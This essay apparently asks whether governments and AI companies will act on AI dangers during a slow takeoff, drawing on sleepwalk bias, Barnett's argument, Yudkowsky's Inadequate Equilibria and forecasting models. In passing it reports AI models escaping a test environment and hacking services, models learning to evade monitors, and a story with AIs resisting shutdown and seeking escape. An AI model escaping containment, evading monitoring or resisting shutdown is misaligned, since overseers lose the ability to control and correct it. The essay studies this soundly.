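# Would gradual, visible AI progress make governments and AI companies act on its dangers? Sleepwalk bias and the record since 2023

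## What would it mean for institutions to respond on their own?

People who work on AI safety disagree about whether governments and AI companies will deal with the dangers of advanced AI on their own. Much of the dispute concerns a future in which AI improves over years and in public view, so that people can see the dangers coming. Optimists point to sleepwalk bias, the tendency to underestimate how much people will do to avert a disaster they can foresee. Pessimists point to civilizational inadequacy, the view that institutions often fail at important tasks because of their incentives, even when people know the right thing to do. The answer affects where safety effort should go, since work that others would have done anyway adds little.

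### The danger, and what it costs to guard against it

The main danger is loss of control. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) takes this to mean that people cannot reliably steer, contain or shut down an autonomous AI system. The UN General Assembly appointed the Panel's 40 experts. The Panel's co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, names three conditions for such a loss: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that lets the system do so.

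A system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. This can happen because engineers train a modern AI model rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Training strengthens whatever scores well on some measure, and the measure captures only part of what the engineers want. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways for this to go wrong. Sometimes the measure is a poor stand-in for the goal. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were right, without making the systems right more often. Sometimes the model draws the wrong lesson from its examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The same fault is more worrying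 in a system that can make long plans, conceal what it is doing and copy itself to other computers, because such a system might resist correction to keep pursuing its goal.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that a perfectly aligned system will stay controllable, but that people might also control a misaligned one if the safety measures around it are good enough. Developers can therefore try to give a model the right aims and also build containment and monitoring that would still work if those aims were wrong.

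Experts disagree about how serious the danger is. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities for severe loss of control, and reported that some experts thought human extinction plausible while others thought such outcomes implausible. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked five services, including the AI model host Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concluded that all three conditions had come together in a real system, but did not predict a severe loss of control. The research literature is more tentative. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies of properties such as deception and self-preservation and found the case for loss of control "weakly plausible". That grade describes the quality of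 the evidence rather than the probability of losing control. It covers systems available up to mid-2025, a year before the attack on Hugging Face.

The second danger is misuse, in which a person deliberately uses AI to do harm, such as breaking into computers or developing a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. Some safety work helps against both dangers. For example, it is useful to test whether a model can copy itself to new machines, since it might do so on its own or because a criminal told it to.

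All of this work takes time and money. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that after the July incident the company paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. The company kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, and it wrote that the new security standards brought "great cost and delays" to its research. Monitoring alone used about a fifth as much computing power as running the monitored models.

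Bengio and colleagues observe that a developer who delays a release for further testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. They add that many of the possible harms would fall on third parties, which gives developers less commercial reason to prevent them. These are common reasons to doubt that companies will do safety work on their own, and they apply even to a company whose managers sincerely want to do it.

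### Slow and fast takeoff

"Takeoff" is the usual word for the transition from AI that is merely useful to AI far beyond human ability. A fast takeoff takes days to months, with little visible warning, while a slow one takes years and has large visible effects along the way.

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano called a takeoff slow, rather than fast, if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year; at 3 percent a year, it takes some 23 years. So even a slow takeoff, by this test, would be an unprecedented boom for the world economy. The four-year doubling has to end before the one-year doubling begins, since otherwise any growing economy that doubled in one year would pass the test automatically.

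Christiano thought a slow takeoff more likely. He argued that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build, so somebody will probably build it first, and an AI only slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would already transform the world. People who expect a fast takeoff reply that a slightly worse design can have a much smaller effect. Chimpanzees, for example, have most of what goes into a human brain but far less than a tenth of the human impact on the planet. The usual answer is that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for general usefulness, whereas engineers select for usefulness at every step, so AI should become useful more smoothly.

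In a fast takeoff, governments and companies have hardly anything to respond to until it is too late, so the outcome depends almost entirely on what people prepared beforehand. Only a slow takeoff gives institutions a visible danger and some time to deal with it.

But "slow" is misleading, and it has had more than one meaning. According to AI Impacts, a reference site on the future of AI, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "slow takeoff" for a change lasting decades or centuries, and "moderate" for one lasting months or years. Christiano's slow takeoff could easily count as moderate by Bostrom's definition. The essay *Davidson on takeoff speeds* describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them. In the model, significantly superhuman AI follows within a year.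 The essay compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but not something one would want to ski down.

A little arithmetic shows how late the visible part can come. The post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* asks the reader to suppose that AI is a perfect substitute for human workers and that its output triples every year. Put human output at a constant 100, and let AI output equal it in year 0:

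| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1 | 101 | |
| −3 | 4 | 104 | 2% |
| −2 | 11 | 111 | 7% |
| −1 | 33 | 133 | 20% |
| 0 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 1 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

The total almost doubles from year −4 to year 0, and more than doubles if human output grows even slightly, so this takeoff counts as slow by Christiano's test. Yet three years before the one-year doubling is complete, AI adds only about a tenth to what humans produce, and a finance minister could attribute that year's growth to a good business cycle. The curve depends on perfect substitution, which is a strong assumption.

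Another problem is that the test measures economic output rather than danger. AI could become hard to control before it transforms the economy. A slow takeoff makes it more likely that people will see the danger in time, but doesn't guarantee it.

### Who can do what

"Institutions" covers bodies with very different powers. Governments can make law, pay for research and negotiate with other states. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) cites California's Senate Bill 53, which counts loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that frontier developers, the companies building the most capable models, should identify, respond to and report. A law can also bind every competitor at once, so that caution doesn't put a company at a disadvantage. But major legislation typically takes years, as Bengio and colleagues note, while the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month.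 A four-year takeoff might leave time for one serious law and perhaps one revision.

Regulators apply the rules that legislatures give them. In the European Union, a code of practice under the AI Act lists loss of control as a systemic risk that covered companies must assess and mitigate, and the EU's AI Office must judge whether they have done so. Government safety institutes, which test advanced models and study their risks, supply some of the technical knowledge this requires. Uuk and colleagues say limited resources force both regulators and safety institutes to choose between addressing loss of control and addressing risks with stronger evidence.

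AI companies can take precautions that outsiders cannot. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sorts these by stage: containing a model in an isolated environment during research, testing its alignment and monitoring it closely while staff use it, and protecting against both misuse and misalignment after public release. A company can also halt a training run without waiting for legislation. Developers know which safety problems turned up in training and how the model did on internal tests, and they keep much of this private. They are therefore best placed to see a danger early, but they also lose the most commercially by stopping for it.

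### Attention, action and adequacy

Saying that institutions "responded" can mean that they noticed the danger, did something about it, or did enough. People debating the question often shift from one meaning to another.

Attention is the easiest response for an institution to make. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that after the attack on Hugging Face, members of the US Congress demanded urgent action to find out what had happened and prevent a repetition. Such a demand doesn't require anyone to act. OpenAI's two-week pause is an example of action, because the company gave up something it wanted.

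Adequacy is harder to illustrate because there is no agreed example of it for AI. It might mean that before a large training run, a developer shows, with the rigour that aviation demands, that the model will not escape control. Engineers call such a structured, evidence-based argument a safety case. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI models as for aircraft or nuclear plants.

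People can pay attention to a danger and still not act, sometimes for good reasons. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which officials who act early may entrench rules that do not work, while officials who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Other people see the danger and carry on anyway. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, given in September 2026, Bengio spoke of a "global awakening" to the danger. He also complained that the leading companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks, offer no convincing technical solutions, and say that they are locked in a race. If he is right, the companies' problem is not a lack of attention.

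It is no safer to assume that institutions that act will do enough. OpenAI contained the July incident, but the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that this gave no assurance that people can keep control of agents that are more capable and better at hiding their activity. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic, its main American rival, were both slowing the release of some models but that neither was stopping. This does not prove that they failed. Anthropic argued that its guardrails already prevented the misbehaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's. If so, Anthropic did not do too little by pausing less. Judging whether institutions have done enough therefore requires some view of how well the safeguards work, as well as a count of laws and pauses.

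### "Unprompted" and "adequate"

A response is unprompted if it would have happened without the people and groups who were already worried about AI catastrophe. A voluntary response is not necessarily unprompted. OpenAI chose to pause, but whether the pause was unprompted depends on where the company's testing habits and danger thresholds came from. Axios notes that most of OpenAI's safety framework, the published rules for what it will test and which safeguards it will add, dates to 2023, when many of the concerns in it were still theoretical. Somebody had to be worried in advance to write such a document, and without it the company might have reacted later, differently, or in much the same way.

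An institution's response counts as unprompted if it did not depend on the people who were already worried about AI, even if others pressed for it. For example, a legislature might act because a hacked company sued or because the news frightened voters. People who become alarmed only after an incident are part of the unprompted response too.

A response is adequate if it makes severe loss of control and catastrophic misuse very unlikely by the time systems capable of either exist. How much that takes depends on how hard the technical problem is, which political will can't change. If engineers can mostly fix misaligned behaviour by finding faults and training them away, companies would remove much of the danger simply because they dislike selling unreliable products, and modest regulation might deal with the rest. But training away visible faults may teach a model to hide others. There is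 some evidence of this, as Bengio and colleagues report that penalising attempts to get around oversight can produce models whose outputs evade the monitoring instead. If that happens, the same companies could fall far short, even with the same budgets and good intentions.

We may not know for a long time which supposition is closer to the truth. Uuk and colleagues found no study whose laboratory results they could confidently apply to real use. They argue that responsible researchers may never be able to run a realistic enough test for the most dangerous properties. Institutions may therefore have to decide how much is enough before they can know.

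Whether institutions would have acted without being pushed affects how much a worried person's further effort is worth, although a safeguard works equally well whoever pressed for it. It is therefore the third of four questions in the chain: as AI visibly advances, will governments, regulators and companies notice the danger, will they act on it, would they have acted without being pushed, and will their response be enough?

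## What is sleepwalk bias, and how does it apply to AI?

The philosopher Stefan Schubert named the bias in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016), a short post about how people predict disasters. He noted that Marx predicted the ruling classes would fail to prevent a bloody revolution. Later forecasters expected environmental disasters, exhausted resources, or computers failing everywhere on the first day of 2000. Schubert thought that most of these catastrophes could have happened, but that people prevented them by working hard and cleverly once they had to, which the forecasters had not taken into account.

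He gave two causes. One is that it's easier to extend a trend than to work out how people will react to it. Predicting when voters and engineers will change the trend requires some theory of how they behave.

The other is that people confuse predictions with warnings. A prediction, in Schubert's sense, is what the speaker would bet on, while a warning describes what will happen unless somebody acts. "This bridge will collapse unless the council repairs it" can be true even if the bridge stands for another century, because the council repaired it. If listeners forget the condition, they remember the warning as a failed prediction.

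Speakers also have a motive to drop the condition "if nobody acts". Everybody expects some action, so a warning about what would happen without any is easy to dismiss. A flat prediction of disaster is more frightening, and the speaker may be glad to be proved wrong if it frightens people into acting. Such a prediction is called self-defeating because people's response to it makes it less likely to come true. The essay *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* uses this idea to explain why climate scientists tend to sound more alarmed in the popular media than in their papers. They worry that a forecast that allows for society's response would calm the fears that drive that response.

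Schubert did not think that people always wake up in time. After readers objected to the post, he added five conditions that make sleepwalking more likely:

1. The catastrophe arrives too fast for anyone to react.
2. It is unclear whether the catastrophe will happen, or the people who would have to act cannot easily observe it coming.
3. They can observe it, but it is not salient enough, especially to voters, to displace more immediate concerns.
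4. Conflict gets in the way, or free-riding, where each party leaves the work to the others.
5. The problem is technically harder than people first thought.

People can fail to notice a danger in time because it develops quickly, is hard to observe or attracts little attention. Even after they notice it, conflict, free-riding and technical difficulty can keep them from dealing with it. Schubert named artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, as a possible example of a danger that is hard to observe. A slow takeoff would make the danger easier to observe, but it would not by itself end a race between companies or make alignment easier.

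Schubert also guessed that forecasters distinguish too little between dangers that people will probably avert and dangers that they will probably sleepwalk into. Suppose people would respond to an approaching asteroid with probability 0.9 and to the slow erosion of farmland with probability 0.3, and a forecaster says 0.4 for both. She is much too pessimistic about the asteroid and a little too optimistic about the farmland. On average she still underestimates the response, at 0.4 against a true 0.6. But if she corrected for this bias by raising both forecasts equally, her farmland forecast would get worse. Schubert concluded that people should model the likely response to each existential risk separately.

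### Schubert's claim and Adams's law

One reader compared the post to a "law" of Scott Adams, the creator of Dilbert, which says that humanity always finds a way to avoid a slow-moving disaster it can see coming. Adams's examples were mass starvation from population growth, nuclear war, oil running out, and American government debt. Other readers disputed some of these examples. They noted that the American deficit had shrunk, but the debt was still growing. They also noted that the Cold War ended when the Soviet Union fell apart peacefully, which surprised almost everyone, so it is an odd example of people seeing a disaster coming and avoiding it.

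Schubert replied that he had claimed only that people expect sleepwalking more often than it happens. A single counterexample refutes Adams's law, which covers every visible slow disaster, but not Schubert's claim. The bias he described is one reason to be less pessimistic, though other reasons might outweigh it, and he allowed that people might be too optimistic about existential risk overall.

The difference affects what counts as evidence. Another reader offered the First World War, the sinking of the Titanic and the 2008 financial crisis as cases of the opposite bias. Schubert asked whether these were just cases of sleepwalking, or whether forecasters had wrongly expected people to act. If everybody predicts a disaster and nobody stops it, the prediction was correct, even though people failed to act. Testing for the bias therefore means comparing what people predicted with what happened.

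### What the bias does to a forecast

Suppose a disaster has a probability of 0.5 if institutions don't respond and 0.05 if they do. Write *r* for the probability that they respond. Then

risk = 0.05 × *r* + 0.5 × (1 − *r*) = 0.5 − 0.45 × *r*.

If *r* is 0.8, the risk is 0.14. A forecaster with sleepwalk bias who puts *r* at 0.2 will estimate the risk at 0.41, almost three times the true figure. She may understand the technology perfectly and only underestimate how much people will respond to the danger.

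The size of her error depends on how well the response works. If a response lowers the risk only from 0.5 to 0.4, the true figure is 0.42 and hers is 0.48, so she is off by only 0.06. Sleepwalk bias therefore leads to badly exaggerated forecasts only when the response is fairly adequate. A pessimist who thinks alignment is too hard for any normal effort to solve can accept everything Schubert wrote and barely change her estimate.

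So far the forecast has had no effect on the response. We now assume that people act on it and, for simplicity, that the chance of a response equals the risk the forecaster announces. If she announces a risk of 0.9, institutions will very probably respond.

| Announced risk | Chance of a response | Resulting risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.48 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
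| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.095 |

Both forecasts are wrong, because the alarming one makes the world fairly safe and the reassuring one makes it dangerous. Only a forecast of about 0.34 comes true, which is the solution of *p* = 0.5 − 0.45 × *p*, or 0.5 divided by 1.45. A forecaster who started at 0.9 and kept revising would move to 0.095, then to 0.46, 0.29 and 0.37, in ever smaller swings around 0.34.

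Economists worried about this long before anyone applied it to AI. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) traces the worry to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in his 1928 thesis that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because a public prediction can negate itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that his claim was too strong. *Performative Prediction* (2023) explains their argument with a square graph. The horizontal axis shows the announced number and the vertical axis shows the outcome that follows, both from 0 to 1. Forecasts that come true lie on the diagonal, where the two are equal. If the outcome changes smoothly with the announcement, the curve runs unbroken from the left edge of the square to the right edge and has to meet the diagonal somewhere, so at least one forecast would come true if announced.

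When people respond abruptly once a forecast crosses a threshold, there may be no forecast that stays accurate after they respond. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, imagine officials who impose social distancing whenever the announced chance of a large Covid outbreak exceeds one half. Distancing would prevent the outbreak, which would otherwise be certain. A forecaster who announces more than one half is therefore wrong because the outbreak never comes, and one who announces one half or less is wrong because it does. This is sometimes called the prophet's dilemma. Governments that do nothing until a danger crosses some threshold, and then do a lot, would put forecasters of AI risk in much the same position.

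An accurate forecast may not be the one that does the most good. In the table, if the forecaster honestly puts the chance of disaster at 0.34, the actual chance is about one in three, but if she falsely puts it at 0.9, the actual chance falls below one in ten. A forecaster who cares more about the outcome than about her record therefore has a reason to exaggerate, and listeners who suspect this have grounds to discount her warnings even when she means them.

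Forecasters can avoid this problem by making the forecast conditional, for example by saying that the risk is 0.5 if institutions do nothing and 0.05 if they respond. People can then act on the forecast without falsifying it. Boeken and colleagues prove that this works when the forecast influences the outcome only through the response named in the condition, and they cite climate projections under different emissions scenarios as an example. Only one of the two conditions will be met, though, so half of the forecast stays unchecked. The usual methods of scoring forecasters also generally fail to reward a correct forecast when it influences the outcome, even if it is conditional.

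*Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* suggests that people disagree so widely about AI risk partly because some assume, without saying so, that governments will regulate strictly, while others assume that they won't. The forecasters at 0.14 and 0.41, for example, agree completely on how dangerous the technology is with a response and without one, but they could argue about AI for years without noticing that their disagreement is about what governments will do.

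### The assumption of an inattentive humanity

Writers on AI risk often made this assumption about governments and the public without stating it. The AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn made it unusually explicit in his story *The next decades might be wild* (2022). In the story's 2030s, hackers steal a drug company's AI model and publish it, and somebody uses it to make a pathogen and releases it at the airport in Dubai. About 1,000 people die before the outbreak dies out. Legislators pass no major law, and the public moves on within a week. Elsewhere in the story, an AI personal assistant seems to have been building a cult whose members would free it from its data centre. A medical AI hacks a computing cluster and resists shutdown until its operators destroy the whole facility. People worry about these events and then forget them as quickly as they would an oil spill or a crypto scam,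 because news audiences and incentives have not changed, even though AI has.

Schubert answered that people would be much more frightened than that. Oil spills are familiar accidents, and nobody takes one as a sign that spills will become more frequent. The harm in Hobbhahn's story comes from a new and poorly understood technology that grows substantially more powerful every year, so Schubert expected the public to take a thousand deaths as a sign that worse was coming.

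The two men also disagreed about governments. In Hobbhahn's scenario, public pressure leads governments to pass some laws on AI safety, but these achieve almost nothing. He blames the difficulty of defining AI in law, close ties between regulators and companies, and officials' fear of damaging an industry that pays so much tax. Schubert thought that economic incentives were weaker and governments stronger than Hobbhahn assumed, and that the government response would be less misdirected. He remarked that Hobbhahn was pessimistic about two fairly independent things, how much people would worry and how well governments could act on the worry. One would expect this pattern from sleepwalk bias, although Hobbhahn could still be right about both. The alarm in Congress after the attack on Hugging Face fits Schubert's view of how much people would worry, but it does not show whether governments can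 act competently.

In November 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett turned Schubert's objection into a general argument. He wrote that many stories about AI catastrophe rest on "the assumption of an inattentive humanity", in which society sees the danger too late or does little about it unless the people already worried about AI intervene dramatically. Barnett connected this assumption with older ideas of a fast takeoff. In a 2011 debate the AI risk theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had described "a brain in a box in a basement", an AI that a small team builds from a few deep insights and that then reprograms itself to become far more intelligent. Nobody would regulate such a project, because there would be nothing to see until the last weeks or hours. Barnett argued that by 2023 AI was developing quite differently, and that people should have stopped assuming society would be inattentive.

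Barnett pointed to how much governments did in 2023, including an executive order by President Biden and an international summit in Britain, while AI was still fairly harmless and a tiny part of the economy. He argued that a society that reacted this much to so little would react more as the systems grew more capable and the public more afraid. He did not claim that the 2023 policies were sufficient.

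Barnett gave three reasons to expect a serious response:

- People think ahead, and they frequently, though not always, rely on the advice of well-informed experts.
- AI will improve continuously and noticeably over years, which gives researchers time to study the failures of particular models and demonstrate them.
- Not being killed by AI is a natural thing for people to care about.

The argument depends most on progress being continuous and noticeable, which amounts to assuming a slow takeoff. One critic replied that he thought a takeoff would most likely last months, with weeks the next most likely and years third. If he is right, we can learn little from the reaction of 2023 about the end of the process, when institutions would have to react many times faster. Relying on experts helps less when they disagree about whether the danger is real, as they do about loss of control. People naturally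 want to survive, but at elections they weigh that against other concerns, such as the price of food.

More importantly, all three reasons concern noticing the danger and wanting to act on it. They address Schubert's worries about speed, obscurity and salience, but not conflict, free-riding or technical difficulty. A government may see the danger, care a great deal about it, and still refuse to slow its own companies while a rival country's companies carry on.

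Barnett granted that the world might take aggressive but badly designed measures that accomplish little. He also granted that alignment might be too hard for any normal amount of regulation to solve, though he saw no strong evidence that it was. If AI deception proved very hard to deal with, he expected the evidence to accumulate and regulators to adjust. But if models learn to hide their failures, regulators could have less evidence to act on even as the danger grows.

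### Does anyone know whether the bias is real?

Schubert supported his claim with examples, and his readers easily found counterexamples. One reader suggested testing the claim properly by drawing a representative sample of predictions and warnings and checking how they turned out. Nobody appears to have done this for warnings of disaster, and it would be difficult. Few warnings come with a probability, so it is often unclear what would count as too pessimistic. A list drawn from memory would include too many failed prophecies that were memorable. A researcher would also have to separate disasters that people averted from disasters that were never coming, because someone who raises a false alarm is wrong about the danger but may have judged people's likely response accurately. Finally, no sample can include a disaster that killed everyone, so a record of survival proves less than it seems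 to.

The closest thing to a test comes from epidemiology. In *The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior*, Pant, Lalovic and colleagues (2026) compared a standard epidemic model, which assumes people keep mixing as before no matter how many die, with three models in which deaths reduce transmission. One of the three divides the original transmission rate by one plus a multiple of the current death rate. They fitted all four models to Covid deaths in 19 American states and the District of Columbia from March to July 2020. Each of the three fitted the data better than the standard model in at least 18 of the 20 places.

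The standard model also overestimated how many people would be infected in total. This is an example of sleepwalk bias. Pant and colleagues proved that, for any given contagiousness, a model that leaves out people's reaction to the epidemic predicts more infections than one that includes it. Yet the standard model underestimated how contagious the virus was in all 20 places. When people's caution slows an epidemic, a modeller who ignores that caution has to attribute the slow growth to a less contagious virus.

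Something similar could happen with AI. An observer who sees few serious incidents and forgets how much work companies put into preventing them may conclude that the systems are less dangerous than they are. Ignoring the human response would then make her too pessimistic about the final harm and too relaxed about the technology. Pant and colleagues warn that in epidemics this mistake could contribute to late or insufficient early measures.

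This is good evidence that ignoring reactions distorts forecasts, but much weaker evidence that human forecasters ignore them. The researchers compared equations fitted after the event, and a modeller may hold behaviour constant for convenience without believing it will stay constant. Their main sample also left out places where deaths were still rising or had stayed high at the end of the period, so it over-represents places where deaths fell.

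Responding late also works unusually well in an epidemic. As deaths mount each day, people become frightened, and their caution still saves most of those who would have died later. *A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics* (Record and Pershing, 2020) found in simulations that a population which responds faster to an epidemic, or to forecasts of it, has a significantly lower peak of infections. An AI catastrophe might not be preceded by a similar series of small harms to learn from, although warning shots could provide those lessons if they come early enough.

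Even if the bias is common, the people who worry about AI may not have it. Schubert thought it would be unsurprising if they did, since most people seem to, but they had thought a great deal about these questions and might have overcome the bias or even overcorrected. The reaction to Barnett's argument suggests that some of them had it until 2023. One critic of Barnett's conclusions conceded that much of the community, himself included, had been wrong about how much AI regulation would come and how soon. But a forecaster who has already corrected for the bias should not correct for it again. In the example above, someone who correctly puts the chance of a response at 0.8 and then raises it to 0.95 to guard against sleepwalk bias will estimate the risk at 0.07 when it is actually 0.14.

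Optimistic predictions can also be self-defeating, and Schubert warned that it would be dangerous to let talk of sleepwalk bias reduce efforts to address existential risk. In the first row of the table, announcing a risk of 0.05 leads to an actual risk of 0.48. Real people seldom adjust their efforts so closely to a forecast. The essay on self-defeating predictions gives the example of the footballer Mohamed Salah, who keeps trying to score when forecasters expect Liverpool to win because he knows they are counting on his goals. A reassuring forecast about AI does harm only if the people whose work it assumes will continue stop working because of it.

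## Why do others expect institutions to fail?

Schubert and Barnett expect people to respond to AI better than forecasters assume. Yudkowsky, who works at the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expects institutions to fail. He gave his general reasons in his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*. According to MIRI's *Announcing "Inadequate Equilibria"* (2017), in the book he extends the idea of an efficient market to guess where society will succeed at things that people widely want.

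Obvious mistakes don't last in an efficient market, because people who notice them can gain by correcting them. If Google shares were plainly too cheap, investors would buy them until the price rose. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2017) compares a lasting bargain to a $20 bill that has lain on the floor of Grand Central Station for a week. Thousands of people have walked past it, so something must be wrong with it. Where people can't gain by correcting a mistake, it can last for decades even when they know about it.

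### Why babies got the wrong fat

Yudkowsky's main example concerns babies who can't digest food and must be fed through a vein. American hospitals had used soybean oil as the fat in this feed since 1961, and many of the babies developed liver disease. In one trial, 18 of 49 babies on soybean oil died or needed a liver transplant, compared with 4 of 42 who received fish oil after their livers were damaged. European regulators had approved a fish-oil product called Omegaven, but as late as 2016 doctors in the United States needed special permission to give it to a child.

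Yudkowsky blames this partly on decision-makers who do not bear the consequences. None of the people involved wanted babies to die, but they stood to lose little if it happened. Somebody had to pay for a large, convincing trial, and researchers and their funders would have gained little from one because scientific journals and universities reward discoveries far more than confirmations. A doctor who used an unapproved formula without permission, meanwhile, could lose her job.

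Another cause is that people who know something often can't pass it on credibly. Yudkowsky compares them to honest sellers of used cars. A buyer can't tell whether a car has a hidden fault, and every seller says it has none, so he offers $8,000 for a sound car worth $10,000. Some honest sellers then withdraw, which makes the remaining cars worse on average and buyers more suspicious. Similarly, parents and politicians hear alarming claims about everything from vaccines to diet and struggle to tell which are true. In a hypothetical example from Slate Star Codex, 10,000 parents have a child with a certain condition, a tenth of them read about it online, and a tenth of those can tell the real warning from the false ones. That leaves a hundred people, too few to move a government agency.

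Finally, people can be stuck in an arrangement that nobody can leave on their own. Game theorists call a situation a Nash equilibrium if each person is doing the best she can, given what everyone else is doing. Researchers send their best work to prestigious journals because universities hire people who publish there, and universities hire those people because the best work appears in those journals. A researcher who ignores the journals loses her career, and a university that ignores them hires worse researchers. One generous person can sometimes fix a system with a single fault, but here a researcher who cared only about saving lives would also need a funder who didn't care about prestige.

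The FDA, the American drug regulator, approved Omegaven on 27 July 2018, eight months after the book came out, for children who already had the liver disease. Texas Medical Center's *New drug helps reverse liver damage in preemies* (2018) reports both the approval and that one Texas hospital had treated nearly 300 babies with the product over the previous decade. Yudkowsky had inferred that everybody able and willing to solve the problem must have had something more important to do, yet somebody was evidently solving it. He also blamed the balance of omega-6 and omega-3 fats too confidently. According to the drug's label, reproduced in a UCSF database, nobody has shown that this balance explains the results.

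Still, babies died during the long delay. The example is good evidence that institutions can be very late to fix a problem that experts understand, but weaker evidence that they never fix it. With AI, acting ten years late might be no better than never acting.

### The same mechanisms in AI policy

Each mechanism has a fairly direct counterpart in the institutions that deal with AI:

| | Regulator | Legislature | Company in a race |
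|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-makers do not bear the consequences | An official who delays a safe model gets complaints at once, while many people share the blame for a dangerous one | Members face voters before most of the benefits of a precaution arrive | Shareholders keep the profits, while outsiders suffer much of the harm |
| Knowledge cannot be passed on credibly | Developers know most about their models and have a motive to reassure | Members struggle to tell a sound warning from lobbying or hype | A company that calls its model dangerous may seem to be advertising its power |
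| Nobody can leave alone | Strict rules may drive developers to a laxer country | A country that slows its own companies may fall behind a rival | A company that pauses may lose customers and staff |

The effect of a regulator's incentives depends on how much she could improve the outcome. Slate Star Codex illustrates the first mechanism with invented scores for officials at the Bank of Japan, which Yudkowsky thought had kept money too tight. An official scores 10 if things go well. If they go badly, she scores 0 if she followed the conventional policy and −10 if she tried something unusual. Suppose an AI regulator faces the same scores, and holding up a release is the unusual policy. If the chance that things go well is *p* when she lets the release proceed and *q* when she holds it up, her expected score is 10*p* for letting it proceed and 10*q* − 10(1 − *q*), or 20*q* − 10, for holding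 it up. She will therefore hold it up only if *q* is greater than 0.5 + *p*/2.

If *p* is 0.5, a delay that raises the chance of a good outcome to 0.7 lowers her score from 5 to 4, while one that raises it to 0.9 increases her score to 8. With these numbers, officials with poor incentives pass up moderate improvements but still take large, obvious ones. So pessimists about AI regulation also need to believe that the evidence will stay ambiguous, or that the available precautions won't help much.

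Races between companies are harder to fix, and the right remedy depends on what a company gets by rushing while its rival is careful. Suppose two companies each get 10 if both are careful and 4 if both rush, and a careful company gets 0 if its rival rushes. If a company that rushes alone gets 12, each does better by rushing whatever the other does, so a promise to be careful is worthless unless somebody enforces it. If a company that rushes alone gets only 8, perhaps because customers avoid it after an accident, each prefers to be careful as long as it trusts the other to be. The companies could then escape the race by committing at the same moment and checking on each other. Yudkowsky thinks the second situation is the frustrating one, because a better arrangement would hold if people could get to it.

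Yudkowsky is more hopeful about legislatures in the book than its reputation suggests. He gives the example of same-sex marriage in the United States. Public support grew slowly while politicians stayed silent, because journalists would have reported an endorsement as a blunder. Then a few politicians endorsed it without being punished, others followed, and the change was soon complete. He thought the silence about advanced AI had broken in a similar way in 2014, when Elon Musk spoke of "summoning the demon". A legislature that has ignored a danger for years may therefore still take it up suddenly.

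### No fire alarm

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky argued that there would never be a moment when everybody feels free to act on AI. He began with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who had students fill in a questionnaire in a room that gradually filled with smoke. Students who were alone responded 75 percent of the time, but those who sat with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10 percent of the time. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody responded even when the smoke made them cough. Each student tried to seem calm to avoid looking panicky, and took the others' calm as a sign that nothing was wrong.

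A fire alarm solves this problem by creating common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows about the alarm, knows that everyone else knows, and so on. Yudkowsky says that an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door, since most alarms are false. People still leave when an alarm rings because nobody looks foolish for doing so.

He expected the signs of approaching general AI to remain open to dispute until it arrived. Even the people closest to an invention often misjudge how near it is. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that uranium couldn't sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw one. AI researchers did not seem to have firm views about timing. In a survey of 352 of them, one group gave even odds that machines would be able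 to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people within 121 years, while a group asked about every task instead gave even odds within 44 years.

Sceptics can also reinterpret each milestone after AI reaches it. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people mostly learned that chess required less general intelligence than they had thought.

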